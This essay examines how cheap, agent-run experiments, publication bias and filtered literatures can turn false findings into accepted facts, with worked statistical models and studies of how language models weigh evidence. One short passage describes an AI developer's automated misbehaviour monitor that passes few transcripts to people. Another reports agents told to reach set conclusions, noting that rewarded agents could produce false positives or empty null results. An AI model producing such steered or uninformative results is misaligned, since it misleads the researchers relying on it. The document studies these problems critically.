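Throughput has already risen more than tenfold in some areas of human research. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collects interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests from a sample of Americans. The data are public, and free software can load them into an analysis program, so anyone can test whether a factor, such as vitamin D, is associated with a condition, such as depression.

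Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched for papers that did little more than this and found 341, as they report in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*. About 4 a year appeared between 2014 and 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers. All of them reported a significant association, and none corrected for multiple tests. Suchak and colleagues treated the papers as one set of 28 tests and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the results that pass. Only 13 of the 28 stayed significant.

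This result depends heavily on the choice of correction. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg correction would have kept all 28, because it keeps every result in a set when the largest p-value is below 0.05, and every paper had already met that threshold. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction is stricter because it allows for any kind of dependence between tests. With 28 tests, its p-value thresholds are about a quarter as large.

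Both corrections are too lenient if researchers ran other tests and didn't publish them. The latest NHANES survey has over 700 variables. Suppose researchers had tested 700 factors for an association with depression and published only the 28 successes. To pass the stricter correction, the twelve strongest associations would all need p-values below about 0.00012. The papers that reported these twelve gave only p < 0.001, so readers can't tell whether they would pass. Suchak and colleagues acknowledge that the number of potential hypotheses is hard to determine.

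The papers also left out data. Of 14 papers on one index of inflammation, 10 used only some of the survey years available. Two of them linked the index to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although data existed from 1999 to 2020. Ten consecutive two-year surveys allow 55 unbroken date ranges, so a researcher who wanted a significant result could try many of them. Some authors may have had good reasons, but Suchak and colleagues criticise the papers for not stating any.

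It isn't clear how much of the surge is due to AI. The number of papers had already risen about eightfold in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. Suchak and colleagues point to standard software for extracting the data and to paper mills, which sell manuscripts to people who want publications. They did not establish which papers involved AI. The surge is better evidence of what happens when tests take little effort and publication is rewarded than of what AI agents do.

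Many of the papers did not test a new association. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, found 411 NHANES papers that studied the same factor and condition as at least one other paper, with only minor differences such as the survey years. Their number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers roughly doubled. To see how easily someone could produce more, they had language models create three manuscripts by rewriting existing papers. Each took about two hours, and none crossed the usual warning level for overlap with a single source in a leading plagiarism checker.

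Byrne and Stender (2025) write in *More science friction for less science fiction* that similar manuscripts have reportedly overwhelmed processes at some journals. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* raises related concerns about papers based on the UK Biobank and on a large project that estimates the global burden of disease.

### Is checking keeping up?

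Measured growth across science as a whole is much smaller. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) tracked 168,553 authors who posted preprints between January 2022 and July 2024. After authors began using language models, their output rose relative to that of non-users by 36% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social science).

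Even those figures are in dispute. The researchers used a detector to infer from a paper's text whether its author had used a language model, and dated each author's adoption from the first flagged paper. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of this research, describes an objection by Renault and colleagues that authors whose output is already rising have more papers to flag, so they are more likely to count as adopters. In simulations, Renault and colleagues found similar increases in output even when language models had no effect. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) defends the link. Either way, the data end in mid-2024 and mostly reflect help with writing, not agents running experiments.

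Peer review was under strain before experiments became cheap and numerous. *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* (2026) cites a 47% rise in scientific publications between 2016 and 2022, while reviewers became less willing to accept invitations.

AI companies have the most direct figures on the use of research agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, estimates that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Before June, total agent time had been lower than human time. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown. A November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), puts the median researcher's agent use in October at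 $2,400 a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August.

These figures measure effort, not the number of hypotheses tested, so they don't show that the laboratory's tenfold increase has happened. They also don't suggest that agents have started adding many weak ideas of their own to the queue. As of August, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote, and people still chose which ideas to pursue. Broken experiments may be a bigger concern for now. In the November figures, agents working alone succeeded at 35% of tasks that involved launching training runs. Some failures will be obvious, but a run launched with the wrong settings can look like a null result.

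Human attention has not grown at the same rate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside the company. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* cites Anthropic's figures that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, and that an automated monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person. The monitor looks for misbehaviour, not false findings, so this isn't a replication rate, but it does show how little of the agents' work a company of this size expects people to read.

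Chauhan (2026) argues in *Dead Science Walking* that AI systems can generate and evaluate thousands of hypotheses before slow human corrections, such as failed replications and retractions, can catch up. This is plausible for any field where people do all the checking. Chauhan also estimates that a typical system amplifies the bias in the published literature by a factor of 2.18, but the figure is the product of three rough guesses and shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

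### Using cheap experiments to check findings

Agents can also do the checking. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, point out that researchers have always known they should try to refute their own claims, but doing so properly took too much time. An agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can attempt a refutation just as easily. Fa and Culjak therefore want every claim to come with the best attempt to prove it false.

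In the original laboratory, repeating all 125 positive findings would increase the number of experiments by only 12.5%. Of the 80 findings about working methods, 64 would pass again, compared with about 2 of the 45 about useless ones. The PPV among findings that passed twice would be about 97%. In the system that Chen and colleagues built, each method trains for half an hour and an agent costs $4 an hour, so all 125 reruns would cost about $250.

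The proportions are the same at ten times the throughput. The laboratory would need 1,250 reruns, but if agents have made experiments ten times cheaper, these would cost the same as 125 did before. The earlier limit of 50 replications applies only if people have to do them or nobody wants to pay for more.

One rerun also raises the share of true claims in the less favourable cases, from 25% to 84% when the extra ideas are weak and from 22% to 82% when the laboratory hides repeated attempts. When both problems are present, one rerun raises the share only from 5% to 45%, but a second brings it to 93%. The two rounds together take about 450 experiments, compared with the 10,000 that produced the claims. However, one rerun at 80% power misses a fifth of real effects by chance, so larger reruns would be better.

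All of this assumes that a false positive has only a 5% chance of passing a rerun, which is true only if the rerun's errors are independent of the original's. If the agents doing the two runs share a buggy scoring script, the errors are not independent, and changing the random seed or the questions would not reveal the bug.

If half of the laboratory's 45 false findings come from a flaw like this, which recurs in every rerun, the PPV after one rerun is 73% instead of 97%. If all 45 came from it, the PPV would fall from 64% to 59%, because the rerun would discard some real effects and none of the false findings. Each further rerun would lower the PPV again.

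Agents have improved fastest at the least independent kind of rerun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which an AI system must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Such reruns catch invented or miscopied numbers with little effort, but they can't detect a false positive calculated correctly from unlucky data, since the same code and data will produce it again.

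Maupin and colleagues found three papers that used NHANES data to report an association between vitamin D and depression. In a fourth analysis of the same survey, Diaz-Amaya and colleagues found that the association disappeared after they adjusted for diet quality and access to food. People who eat badly may have both less vitamin D and more depression. A reader who counted papers would find three that support the association and one that doesn't, but those three share the same data and the flaw that the fourth corrected.

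Fa and Culjak had two agents analyse the same question with one round of NHANES data. They told one agent to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other to find no correlation. Both appeared to succeed, with p-values of 0.0006 and 0.855, but their results conflict less than the p-values suggest. The first agent estimated that depression questionnaire scores drop by 0.045 points for each additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood. The second agent's 95% confidence interval for the same increase ran from a drop of 0.05 points to a rise of 0.06, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent's analysis was too imprecise to detect the association, so it did not refute it. An agent rewarded for refuting claims could produce uninformative null results like this one as easily as other agents produce false positives.

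Each additional rerun adds less evidence, even when the reruns are partly independent. Kamitani and Shirakawa note that successes that share a model, a shortcut or contaminated data are correlated, so the evidence from them levels off. By a standard formula, if the errors of any two runs have a correlation of 0.2, averaging ten runs is as informative as averaging 3.6 independent ones, and no number of runs can be more informative than five independent ones. They also distinguish selection from leakage, in which information about the right answers gets into the analysis. Correcting for the number of attempts helps with selection, but only independent verification addresses leakage.

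Agents that check other agents' reports can also miss the same errors as each other. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested automated auditors on research reports about an astronomical dataset. One report gave the coverage in one band of light as 58.7%, although the true figure was 44.3%, and only 3 of 6 auditors noticed. In another case, a report understated how often a classifier confused two rare classes, and 5 of 9 auditors caught it. The auditors had a common reason to miss these errors, because the correct numbers were in secondary output files and not in the summaries or main results tables. If auditors instead missed errors independently, and each had a 50% chance of spotting one, all five in a group of five would miss it only about 3% of the time. Putting the correct numbers in the main tables would probably help more than adding auditors.

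## How a false claim comes to be accepted as fact

An error that every auditor misses stays in the literature, but it may do little harm if nobody relies on it. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* distinguishes publication from "canonization", the later step in which a field comes to take a finding for granted. After a field accepts an invalid finding, researchers can spend years of effort and money on it.

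Researchers usually accept a claim only after several experiments support it. This protects against false claims when null results are reported, because a false claim is unlikely to pass several tests in a row. But if most null results go unreported, enough tests of a false claim will produce several published successes.

### How belief rises and falls

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models how a false claim comes to be accepted as fact. In the model, researchers repeatedly test a single claim, which is either true or false, usually with different kinds of experiment. Every test has the same power and false positive rate. Researchers publish some of the results, and are more likely to publish a positive finding than a null one.

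Readers see only the published results. After each one, they use Bayes' rule to update the probability that the claim is true. They know the power and false positive rate of the tests, but they wrongly assume that researchers publish everything. Once the probability rises above an upper threshold, they accept the claim as fact and testing stops. If the probability falls below a lower threshold, they reject the claim.

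The arithmetic is easiest in log odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. On this scale, each published result moves belief by a fixed amount:

change after a positive finding = ln(power / false positive rate)

change after a null result = ln((1 − power) / (1 − false positive rate))

A reader who assumes 80% power and a 5% false positive rate adds 2.77 for a positive finding and subtracts 1.56 for a null result. Suppose this reader starts out undecided, at 50%. One positive finding raises the probability to 94%. A null result then lowers it to 77%, and a second one to 41%. (These figures, and all the calculations for this reader below, are illustrations under assumed values.)

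A null result is weaker evidence against a claim than a positive result is for it, because a true claim produces a null result in 20% of tests, while a false claim produces a positive result in only 5%.

### The break-even null reporting rate

Suppose researchers test a false claim 100 times. On average, they get 5 positive findings and 95 null results. The positive findings add about 14 to the log odds. If all the null results were visible, they would subtract about 148, and readers would soon reject the claim. But if only about 9 of the 95 were visible, they would subtract just 14, and belief would tend to stay where it was. With fewer visible null results than that, readers would tend to move towards accepting the false claim.

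This break-even null reporting rate depends on the real false positive rate of the tests:

break-even rate = (false positive rate × 2.77) / ((1 − false positive rate) × 1.56)

The formula assumes that all positive findings are visible. If some are not, the break-even rate refers to how visible null results are relative to positive ones.

If the real false positive rate is 5%, researchers must report about 9% of null results to keep belief in a false claim from tending to rise. If the real rate is 20% but readers still assume 5%, this break-even rate is about 44%. If readers assume 5% but the real rate is above about 36%, belief in a false claim tends to rise even if researchers report every null result. A field could exceed that threshold if agents routinely run many analyses of each dataset, since the earlier example of 20 moderately correlated analyses produced a false positive rate of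 42%.

The table shows how often readers accept a false claim if they start out 50% confident that it is true and require 99.9% certainty to accept or reject it.

| Visibility of null results relative to positive findings | False claims accepted, real false positive rate 5% | False claims accepted, real false positive rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 | 98% | over 99% |
| 9% | about 50% | over 99% |
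| 20% | 6% | 95% |
| 1 in 3 | 1% | 73% |
| Equal | under 0.1% | 5% |

The one-in-three row corresponds to the TESS survey experiments, and the one-in-thirty row to the strongest selection that the psychology figures might imply. If tests really have a 5% false positive rate, a field in the one-in-three row seldom accepts false claims, while a field in the one-in-thirty row almost always does. But if the real false positive rate is 20%, even a field in the one-in-three row accepts most false claims. In all of these cases, readers accept true claims more than 99.9% of the time.

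Nissen and colleagues also calculated that true claims almost always became accepted as fact, while whether false ones did depended heavily on how often null results were published. In one case with 60% power, a 5% false positive rate and strict standards, readers were likely to accept a false claim unless null results were at least 20% as likely as positive ones to be published. A press release about the work, *Does 'publication bias' affect the 'canonization' of facts in science?* (2016), says that researchers often have to publish 20–30% of null results to prevent false claims from becoming accepted as fact.

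These thresholds are higher than the 9% break-even rate partly because a field at that rate still accepts about half of its false claims. Lower power also raises the break-even rate, since a null result from a weak test is weaker evidence. If readers know how weak the tests are, the rate is about 15% at 60% power and 42% at 20% power. A field that runs many forty-prompt experiments would therefore need to report a much larger share of its null results than one that runs a few large experiments.

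### Null results rewritten as successes

To show how often results are reported in practice, Nissen and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. Researchers published 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive. Of the 24 negative trials, they published only 3 as negative and another 5 as positive.

In the model, an agent that turns a null result into a success by changing the analysis does more damage than one that discards it. Suppose researchers ran 100 trials of a useless drug with a 5% false positive rate and these publication rates. If they only hid null results, readers would see about 5 positive trials and 12 null ones, and belief in the drug would tend to fall. If they also rewrote null results as positive at the rate seen in the antidepressant trials, readers would see about 25 positive trials and 12 null ones, and belief would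 rise quickly.

### Why stricter standards may not help

Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim protects readers only if enough null results are visible. When null results are a third as visible as positive ones, raising the required certainty from 90% to 99.9% cuts the share of false claims accepted as fact from 17% to 1%. When they are one-thirtieth as visible, the same change raises that share from 83% to 98%.

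A stricter standard makes readers wait for more results before deciding. The longer they wait, the less the outcome depends on luck in the first few experiments and the more it depends on the average direction of the published results. If that direction is wrong, waiting makes the mistake more likely. Nissen and colleagues found that stricter standards had this effect in some of their cases, but they don't recommend lower standards, which would make the outcome depend more on chance.

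Running tests faster doesn't change the direction either, but it shortens the process. In the one-in-thirty case, a false claim takes about 90 tests to reach a verdict, and only about seven of them become public. A group of AI agents could run 90 tests in a weekend, whereas a field that ran ten a year would need about nine years, during which someone might notice that the idea doesn't work.

Readers' underlying mistake is to treat the published record as complete. For a reader who knew that null results were one-thirtieth as visible as positive ones, a published success would multiply the odds that a claim is true by only 1.6, instead of 16. A published null result would divide those odds by about 47, instead of about 5, because true claims would so rarely produce null results that anyone saw. This reader would be right to give a single published null result more weight than several successes.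 But few readers know how often null results are reported in their field, and the correction also assumes that researchers choose at random which null results to publish.

### What could stop a false claim

Null results may become easier to publish when they contradict something people believe. Nissen and colleagues give the example of a hypothesis in evolutionary ecology that links bodily symmetry to attractiveness and mating success. The first papers all reported strong links. Null results appeared more often as the hypothesis became established, probably because journals had become more interested in them.

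In a second version of the model, the chance of publishing a null result rises with belief in the claim. If the chance is 10% for a claim nobody believes, it is 95% for one that readers think is 94% likely to be true. In many cases, this substantially reduces the number of false claims accepted as fact, though some are still accepted. The effect might be weaker with AI agents, because a person who sees an agent fail to reproduce an accepted result could reasonably suspect a bug and delete the run.

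Nissen and colleagues also point out several ways real research may do better than their model. Researchers may lose interest in a claim that keeps producing mixed results, and leave it unresolved. They may need less evidence to discard a claim than to accept it. Tests of a false claim may also produce positive findings in opposite directions. For example, a method may appear to increase flattery in some experiments and reduce it in others, and a reader who combines the studies should notice the inconsistency. Accepted facts can also conflict, which gives researchers a reason to retest them.

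These are good reasons not to treat the percentages in the table as forecasts. Nissen and colleagues also limit their conclusion to small facts that a field settles with one or two dozen studies. They exclude claims, such as the link between smoking and cancer, that rest on a huge amount of evidence and have survived attacks from well-funded opponents. A claim that some training method reduces flattery is much closer to the small facts.

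The model is probably too optimistic about null results, though, because it assumes that every test has the stated power. University of Washington's *Researchers model how 'publication bias' does—and doesn't—affect the 'canonization' of facts* (2016) describes how a mistaken account of stomach ulcers lasted for about half a century. A researcher named Palmer used methods that could not have detected *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium now known to cause ulcers. His null result was public, and it helped establish the false claim. Readers who assumed the test had 80% power would have counted the result as fairly strong evidence, even though it provided none.

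### Can hiding null results be useful?

McElreath and Smaldino (2015) reached a more favourable view of hidden null results in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*. Their model follows many hypotheses at once. In each period, a researcher either tests a new hypothesis or retests a randomly chosen published one. Readers judge each hypothesis by its tally, the number of published positive findings minus published null results.

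McElreath and Smaldino compare replication to chromatography, which separates mixed pigments as they travel along paper at different speeds. Replication tends to move true hypotheses towards positive tallies and false ones towards negative ones, and publishing failed replications greatly speeds up this separation. In one example, only 1 in 1,000 new hypotheses is true, and studies have 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. If researchers publish only successes, a hypothesis needs a tally of about 8 before it is almost certainly true. If they also publish failed replications, more than 80% of hypotheses with a tally of 3 or higher are true.

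McElreath and Smaldino found, however, that leaving null results from first tests of new hypotheses unpublished either improves the reliability of the record or makes almost no difference to it. In the same example, about 95% of new hypotheses fail their first test, so if researchers published all these failures and then chose replications at random, most replications would retest hypotheses that had already failed.

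Nissen and colleagues doubt that this finding applies to real science, because a tally discards information. Three positive findings and four null results give a tally of −1, and so does a single null result. With 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, the seven results together multiply the odds that the hypothesis is true by 8, while the single null result divides them by nearly 5. Missing null results may help a reader who has to rely on tallies, but a reader who can count positive and null results separately has no reason to want fewer null results. Nissen and colleagues found no advantage to selective publication in their own model, though they accept that writing and reading papers takes resources.

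The objection is correct, but it doesn't fully refute the argument. The wasted replications come from how researchers choose what to repeat, and researchers with limited time might still choose badly if each success were listed among twenty failures. This is a reason to keep null results in a searchable form without giving each one a full paper.

The argument for suppressing null results also leaves out the case of the ten agents. In McElreath and Smaldino's model, a hypothesis that fails its first test and goes unpublished disappears, so nobody unknowingly tests it again. McElreath and Smaldino acknowledge that they don't count the effort researchers waste when they don't know about one another's null results, and they suspect that their model therefore exaggerates the case for ignoring null results.

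Under both models, researchers should report failures to replicate a published positive result. McElreath and Smaldino found that reporting these failures helps even when the replications have only 50% power.

### When AI systems read the filtered record

Like human researchers, AI research agents search the literature for ideas and evidence, and later agents may read their reports. Chauhan argues that this loop can amplify the bias in the published record. To measure the bias, Chauhan defines the null result gap as the share of hypotheses that a literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or that replicate.

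Chauhan estimates the gap at 0.60 for drug discovery, 0.56 for psychology and 0.35 for cancer biology. For psychology, Chauhan assumes that papers present 92% of hypotheses as successful, then subtracts 36%, the share of studies that succeeded when a large project repeated 100 of them. The 92% matches a 2010 analysis, cited in *Preventing the ends from justifying the means*, that found over 92% of psychology and psychiatry papers claimed support for their hypothesis. The 92% and the 36% therefore appear to come from different sets of papers.

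The more serious problem is that a replication rate isn't the share of claims that are true. Some repeats of true claims fail by chance. If the repeats had a 5% false positive rate, a 36% success rate would imply that about 41% of the claims were true at 80% power, or about 69% at 50% power. The gap would then be 0.51 or 0.23, respectively, instead of 0.56. These figures depend on assumed values, and nobody knows the true share. Chauhan describes the estimates as order-of-magnitude and notes that these fields were chosen because their replication records are unusually well documented, so they don't represent science as a whole.

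Chauhan then introduces an amplification index, the product of three factors that measure how much an AI system favours positive evidence when it retrieves papers, writes about them and evaluates the result. With factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, the index is the 2.18 mentioned earlier. But Chauhan uses the same name for a second calculation, which also multiplies by the psychology gap and gives 1.22. The first number is a ratio and the second is a scaled gap, so readers can't compare them.

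Neither number is possible for the gap in psychology. If papers already present 92% of hypotheses as successful, an AI system can raise that to 100% at most. With 36% of claims true, the gap would grow by about 14%, from 0.56 to 0.64. Chauhan says the index isn't a probability and a value above 1 represents a "saturated regime", but this makes it hard to know what a doubling would mean.

The three factors also don't measure what the index needs. Chauhan bases the retrieval factor partly on the publication bias in TESS. That selection happens before any AI system searches the literature, so the null result gap already includes it. The evaluation factor comes from evidence that language models acting as judges favour answers because of their position or length, which may have nothing to do with whether a finding is positive. Chauhan calls the factors first-order estimates and points out that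 lower ones still give an index above 1, but any three factors above 1 would do so.

Chauhan describes "ghost evidence", in which several AI systems draw on the same biased literature and later systems cite their reports as independent support. In Nissen and colleagues' model, a reader who starts out 50% sure of a claim needs three positive findings, with no null results, to reach 99.9% certainty. If one false positive reappears in two AI-written reports and the reader counts all three as separate experiments, the claim becomes an accepted fact after a single test, without any agent having invented anything. Chauhan acknowledges that a related failure, in which an AI system repeats a claim and the repetition is later mistaken for a replication, is so far supported by structural arguments but no direct evidence.

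Another of Chauhan's examples is ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it. A large replication in 2016 found little support for the effect. An AI agent that retrieved only the earlier papers would find many apparent successes and could propose new experiments based on them while citing only real papers.

AI systems could also narrow the gap. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that they can record every experiment they attempt, including failures, and adds that inconclusive results should stay labelled as inconclusive. A log that also recorded each experiment's sensitivity would have helped Palmer's readers.

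### How language models handle conflicting evidence

If agents are going to read this literature, it matters whether they give the right weight to the null results they see. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. Models received a biological hypothesis, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. They then saw up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time, and estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true. Half of the hypotheses were true.

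On average, every model raised its probability for a hypothesis after supporting evidence, lowered it after refuting evidence and changed it little after inconclusive evidence. Given one true and one false hypothesis, two frontier models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, would assign the higher probability to the true one about three-quarters of the time. But their probabilities were generally too low, and their overall accuracy was not significantly better than if they had answered 50% every time.

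This is some evidence that language models do not always lean towards believing a claim. However, the models saw supporting and refuting results together in a standard format. Igoe and colleagues did not test whether the models would suspect that something was missing if the unfavourable results were removed, as they would be for an agent reading a filtered literature.

Both frontier models also changed their estimates by more than individual results justified. In Nissen and colleagues' model, a reader who doubled the size of every update would accept a claim after two positive findings instead of three. The break-even rate would stay the same, since null results would count double too, but the verdict would depend more on which results came first. Igoe and colleagues reduced the overreaction by training a smaller open model to give accurate probabilities. One version made updates close to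 the right size, so this weakness seems correctable, at least on tasks like those in the training data.

Models may handle conflicting findings less well when they have to extract them from ordinary scientific prose. In *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026) built logic puzzles in which no answer could satisfy every constraint. One answer satisfied the most constraints, and another satisfied fewer but was closer to what biologists would expect. When they stated the constraints directly, GPT-5.6 Sol found the answer that satisfied the most constraints in 90% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 96%. When they rewrote the constraints as reports from different laboratories, Claude Opus 5 often chose the biologically expected answer instead. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers shifted less, and the shifts were not statistically significant.

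Relying on background knowledge is often sensible, because a surprising report is more likely to be wrong than an expected one. It becomes a problem if that knowledge comes from a literature that is missing null results. An agent that discounts a new null result because it contradicts an accepted claim would remove the correction that Nissen and colleagues found most helpful. The puzzles were artificial, so they don't show how often this happens in real literature reviews.

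Summaries can also lose information. Chauhan cites a 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee in which language models overgeneralised scientific claims in 26–73% of summaries, depending on the model. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to broaden a claim. For example, a paper might report that a method reduced flattery on opinion questions but had no detectable effect on factual ones. A summary stating only that the method reduces flattery would omit the null result.

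Language models can fail to recognize that a paper has been retracted, even though a retraction is a public notice that the journal has withdrawn it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of public attention. All the retractions were at least nine months older than the models' training data. The models classified 82% to 88% of the papers as not retracted. When they did identify a retraction, the reasons they gave were usually wrong.

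Asking several models would not have helped much. All three missed the retraction for 125 of the 161 papers, compared with about 98 if their errors had been independent. The models very rarely called a sound paper retracted, but they couldn't identify unreliable papers by reading them. When Thelwall asked whether published articles contained clear errors in their methods, the models flagged most articles in each of the eight journals tested, and one model flagged at least 97% in every journal.

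Stronger models than these were available in 2026, and Thelwall limits the conclusion to models working offline. An agent with web access could find the retraction notice if it searched for one, but it could not find an unreported null result this way because there would be no notice.

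## How missing null results misdirect effort between alignment agendas

Believing one false finding may waste a few experiments, but deciding which alignment agenda should get more researchers and computing power means weighing hundreds of findings. Missing null results can distort that decision even if every report is honest.

Experienced researchers are guided by published papers and by their memory of what they and their colleagues tried without success. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, observes that people pass on this knowledge of failures through mentoring and conversation, while the literature records what worked. An AI agent that searches the literature for its next idea doesn't have access to those conversations. Lee also suspects that language models overestimate how often experiments succeed, because they learned from a literature full of successes. Lee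 proposes testing this by asking models to predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, but has not run the test.

### Two agendas with the same number of true findings

Suppose a fund is choosing between two agendas. This example and the calculations based on it use assumed values, not measurements. Researchers on agenda A run 1,000 experiments on fairly promising ideas, 10% of which are right. Researchers on agenda B use AI agents to run 5,000 experiments on weaker ideas, 2% of which are right. Each agenda therefore tests 100 true hypotheses and, with 80% power, detects 80 of them. The table shows the results for two false positive rates.

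| | A, 5% rate | B, 5% rate | A, 30% rate | B, 30% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| True positive findings | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| False positive findings | 45 | 245 | 270 | 1,470 |
| All positive findings | 125 | 325 | 350 | 1,550 |
| Success rate | 12.5% | 6.5% | 35% | 31% |
| PPV | 64% | 25% | 23% | 5% |

With a 5% false positive rate, agenda B has 325 positive findings and agenda A has 125. A fund that sees only these findings will think B is much more productive, although B's lead of 200 comes entirely from false positives. Once the fund learns how many experiments each agenda ran, it will rank A higher, because 12.5% of A's experiments gave positive results and only 6.5% of B's did.

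Counting attempts helps less when the tests are poor. With a 30% false positive rate, the success rates are 35% and 31%, because most successes in both agendas are due to chance. The fund could still work out how good the ideas were if it knew the false positive rate exactly:

share of hypotheses that are true = (success rate − false positive rate) / (power − false positive rate)

This gives 10% for A and 2% for B. But if the fund thought B's false positive rate was 25% when it was 30%, it would estimate that 11% of B's ideas were right and prefer B. If B's false positive rate were 5%, the same proportional mistake would raise the estimate for B to only about 3%, still well below A's.

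False positive rates that high are plausible where researchers compare new methods with weak baselines. Lee cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles on machine learning methods for solving equations of fluid flow. In the review, 93% of the articles claimed to beat standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. Anyone counting successes would find about 76, but only about 16 of those came from comparisons with a reasonable baseline.

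The harm also depends on how the fund uses the counts. If it gave the next 6,000 experiments to the agenda with more findings, B would get them and yield 96 more true effects, whereas A would have yielded 480 if its ideas had stayed as good. Since nobody would then be working on A, no new results would reveal the mistake.

A fund that instead divides each round of 6,000 experiments in proportion to the previous round's positive findings will gradually correct its allocation, because A produces more positive findings per experiment. A's share of the experiments rises from 17% to 28%, then 43%, then 59%, passing half after three adjustments. With a 30% false positive rate, passing half takes 14 adjustments.

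A high success rate doesn't by itself make an agenda more valuable. B's researchers might be looking for something rarer and more useful, and A's could raise their success rate by testing only obvious ideas. If B's experiments cost a fifth as much as A's, each true effect costs the same to find in both agendas, but B's users have to weed out 245 false findings, compared with 45 for A's users.

### Repeating the same dead ends

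Unreported null results also waste effort within an agenda. Suppose teams try a useless idea one after another, each searching for earlier reports before it starts. If each null result has a probability r of becoming visible, an average of 1/r teams will test the idea before a null result appears. That average is five teams if r is 20%, the share of null results from the TESS archive that reached print, and 50 teams if r is 2%.

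Fifty is probably too high, because a false success is likely to turn up sooner. If tests have a 5% false positive rate and teams report every success, the chance that the first visible report is a false success is:

false positive rate / (false positive rate + (1 − false positive rate) × r)

This is 21% when r is 20% and 72% when r is 2%. Later teams would then build on the idea instead of dropping it.

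AI agents can waste effort even when they report every result. Independent runs tend to settle on similar strategies, so ten agents that start at the same time may all test the same unsuccessful idea before any of them has a result to report.

Some repetition is useful. For an idea with a 10% prior, one null result from a test with 80% power lowers the probability that it works to about 2%, and a second lowers it to about 0.5%. But this requires someone to see both results. If five teams each get a null result and don't share it, each team still puts the probability at about 2%.

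Lee argues that leaving null results unpublished used to make sense, because finding a relevant failure often took more effort than trying the idea again, and that language models have reversed this by making search easier. But agents have also made trying again cheaper. In the system that Chen and colleagues built, a half-hour agent run costs about $2, so five runs of the same useless method cost about $10. Lee's argument is stronger for experiments that remain expensive.

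Lee also cites a 2009 estimate by Chalmers and Glasziou that 85% of research investment is avoidably wasted. Unpublished null results are only one of the causes, so this figure doesn't measure the waste from unpublished null results alone.

### Sparse autoencoders

Published null results have helped to change what interpretability researchers work on. These results concerned sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool for making sense of a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Individual neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated concepts. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a set of features. There are often many more features than activations, but only a few features can be active at once. Researchers hoped that each feature would correspond to a single concept. For example, Anthropic found a feature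 for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make a chatbot that brought the bridge into every answer.

A summary of Wiblin's 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, calls sparse autoencoders (SAEs) "the field's biggest bet". It was hard to tell whether SAEs worked, because nobody knows which concepts a language model uses. Researchers therefore mostly judged them by indirect measures, such as how accurately they reconstructed the model's activations.

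In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that SAEs helped with practical tasks. They found few positive results, but also "surprisingly few negative results", and knew of only two negative ones. Researchers may have run few such tests, so the shortage doesn't show that they were hiding failures.

Kantamneni and colleagues then ran their own test, training probes (simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations) on 113 datasets. One task was to tell whether a named athlete played basketball, and another was whether a headline had made the front page. For each dataset, they chose the best probe on validation data and scored it on test data, once with SAE-based probes among the candidates and once without.

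Including the SAE probes slightly lowered the average score. They also didn't help on average when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that if they had built probes from many SAEs and picked the best by its test score, they could have wrongly concluded that SAEs were better. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, describes how SAEs repeatedly looked promising, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline.

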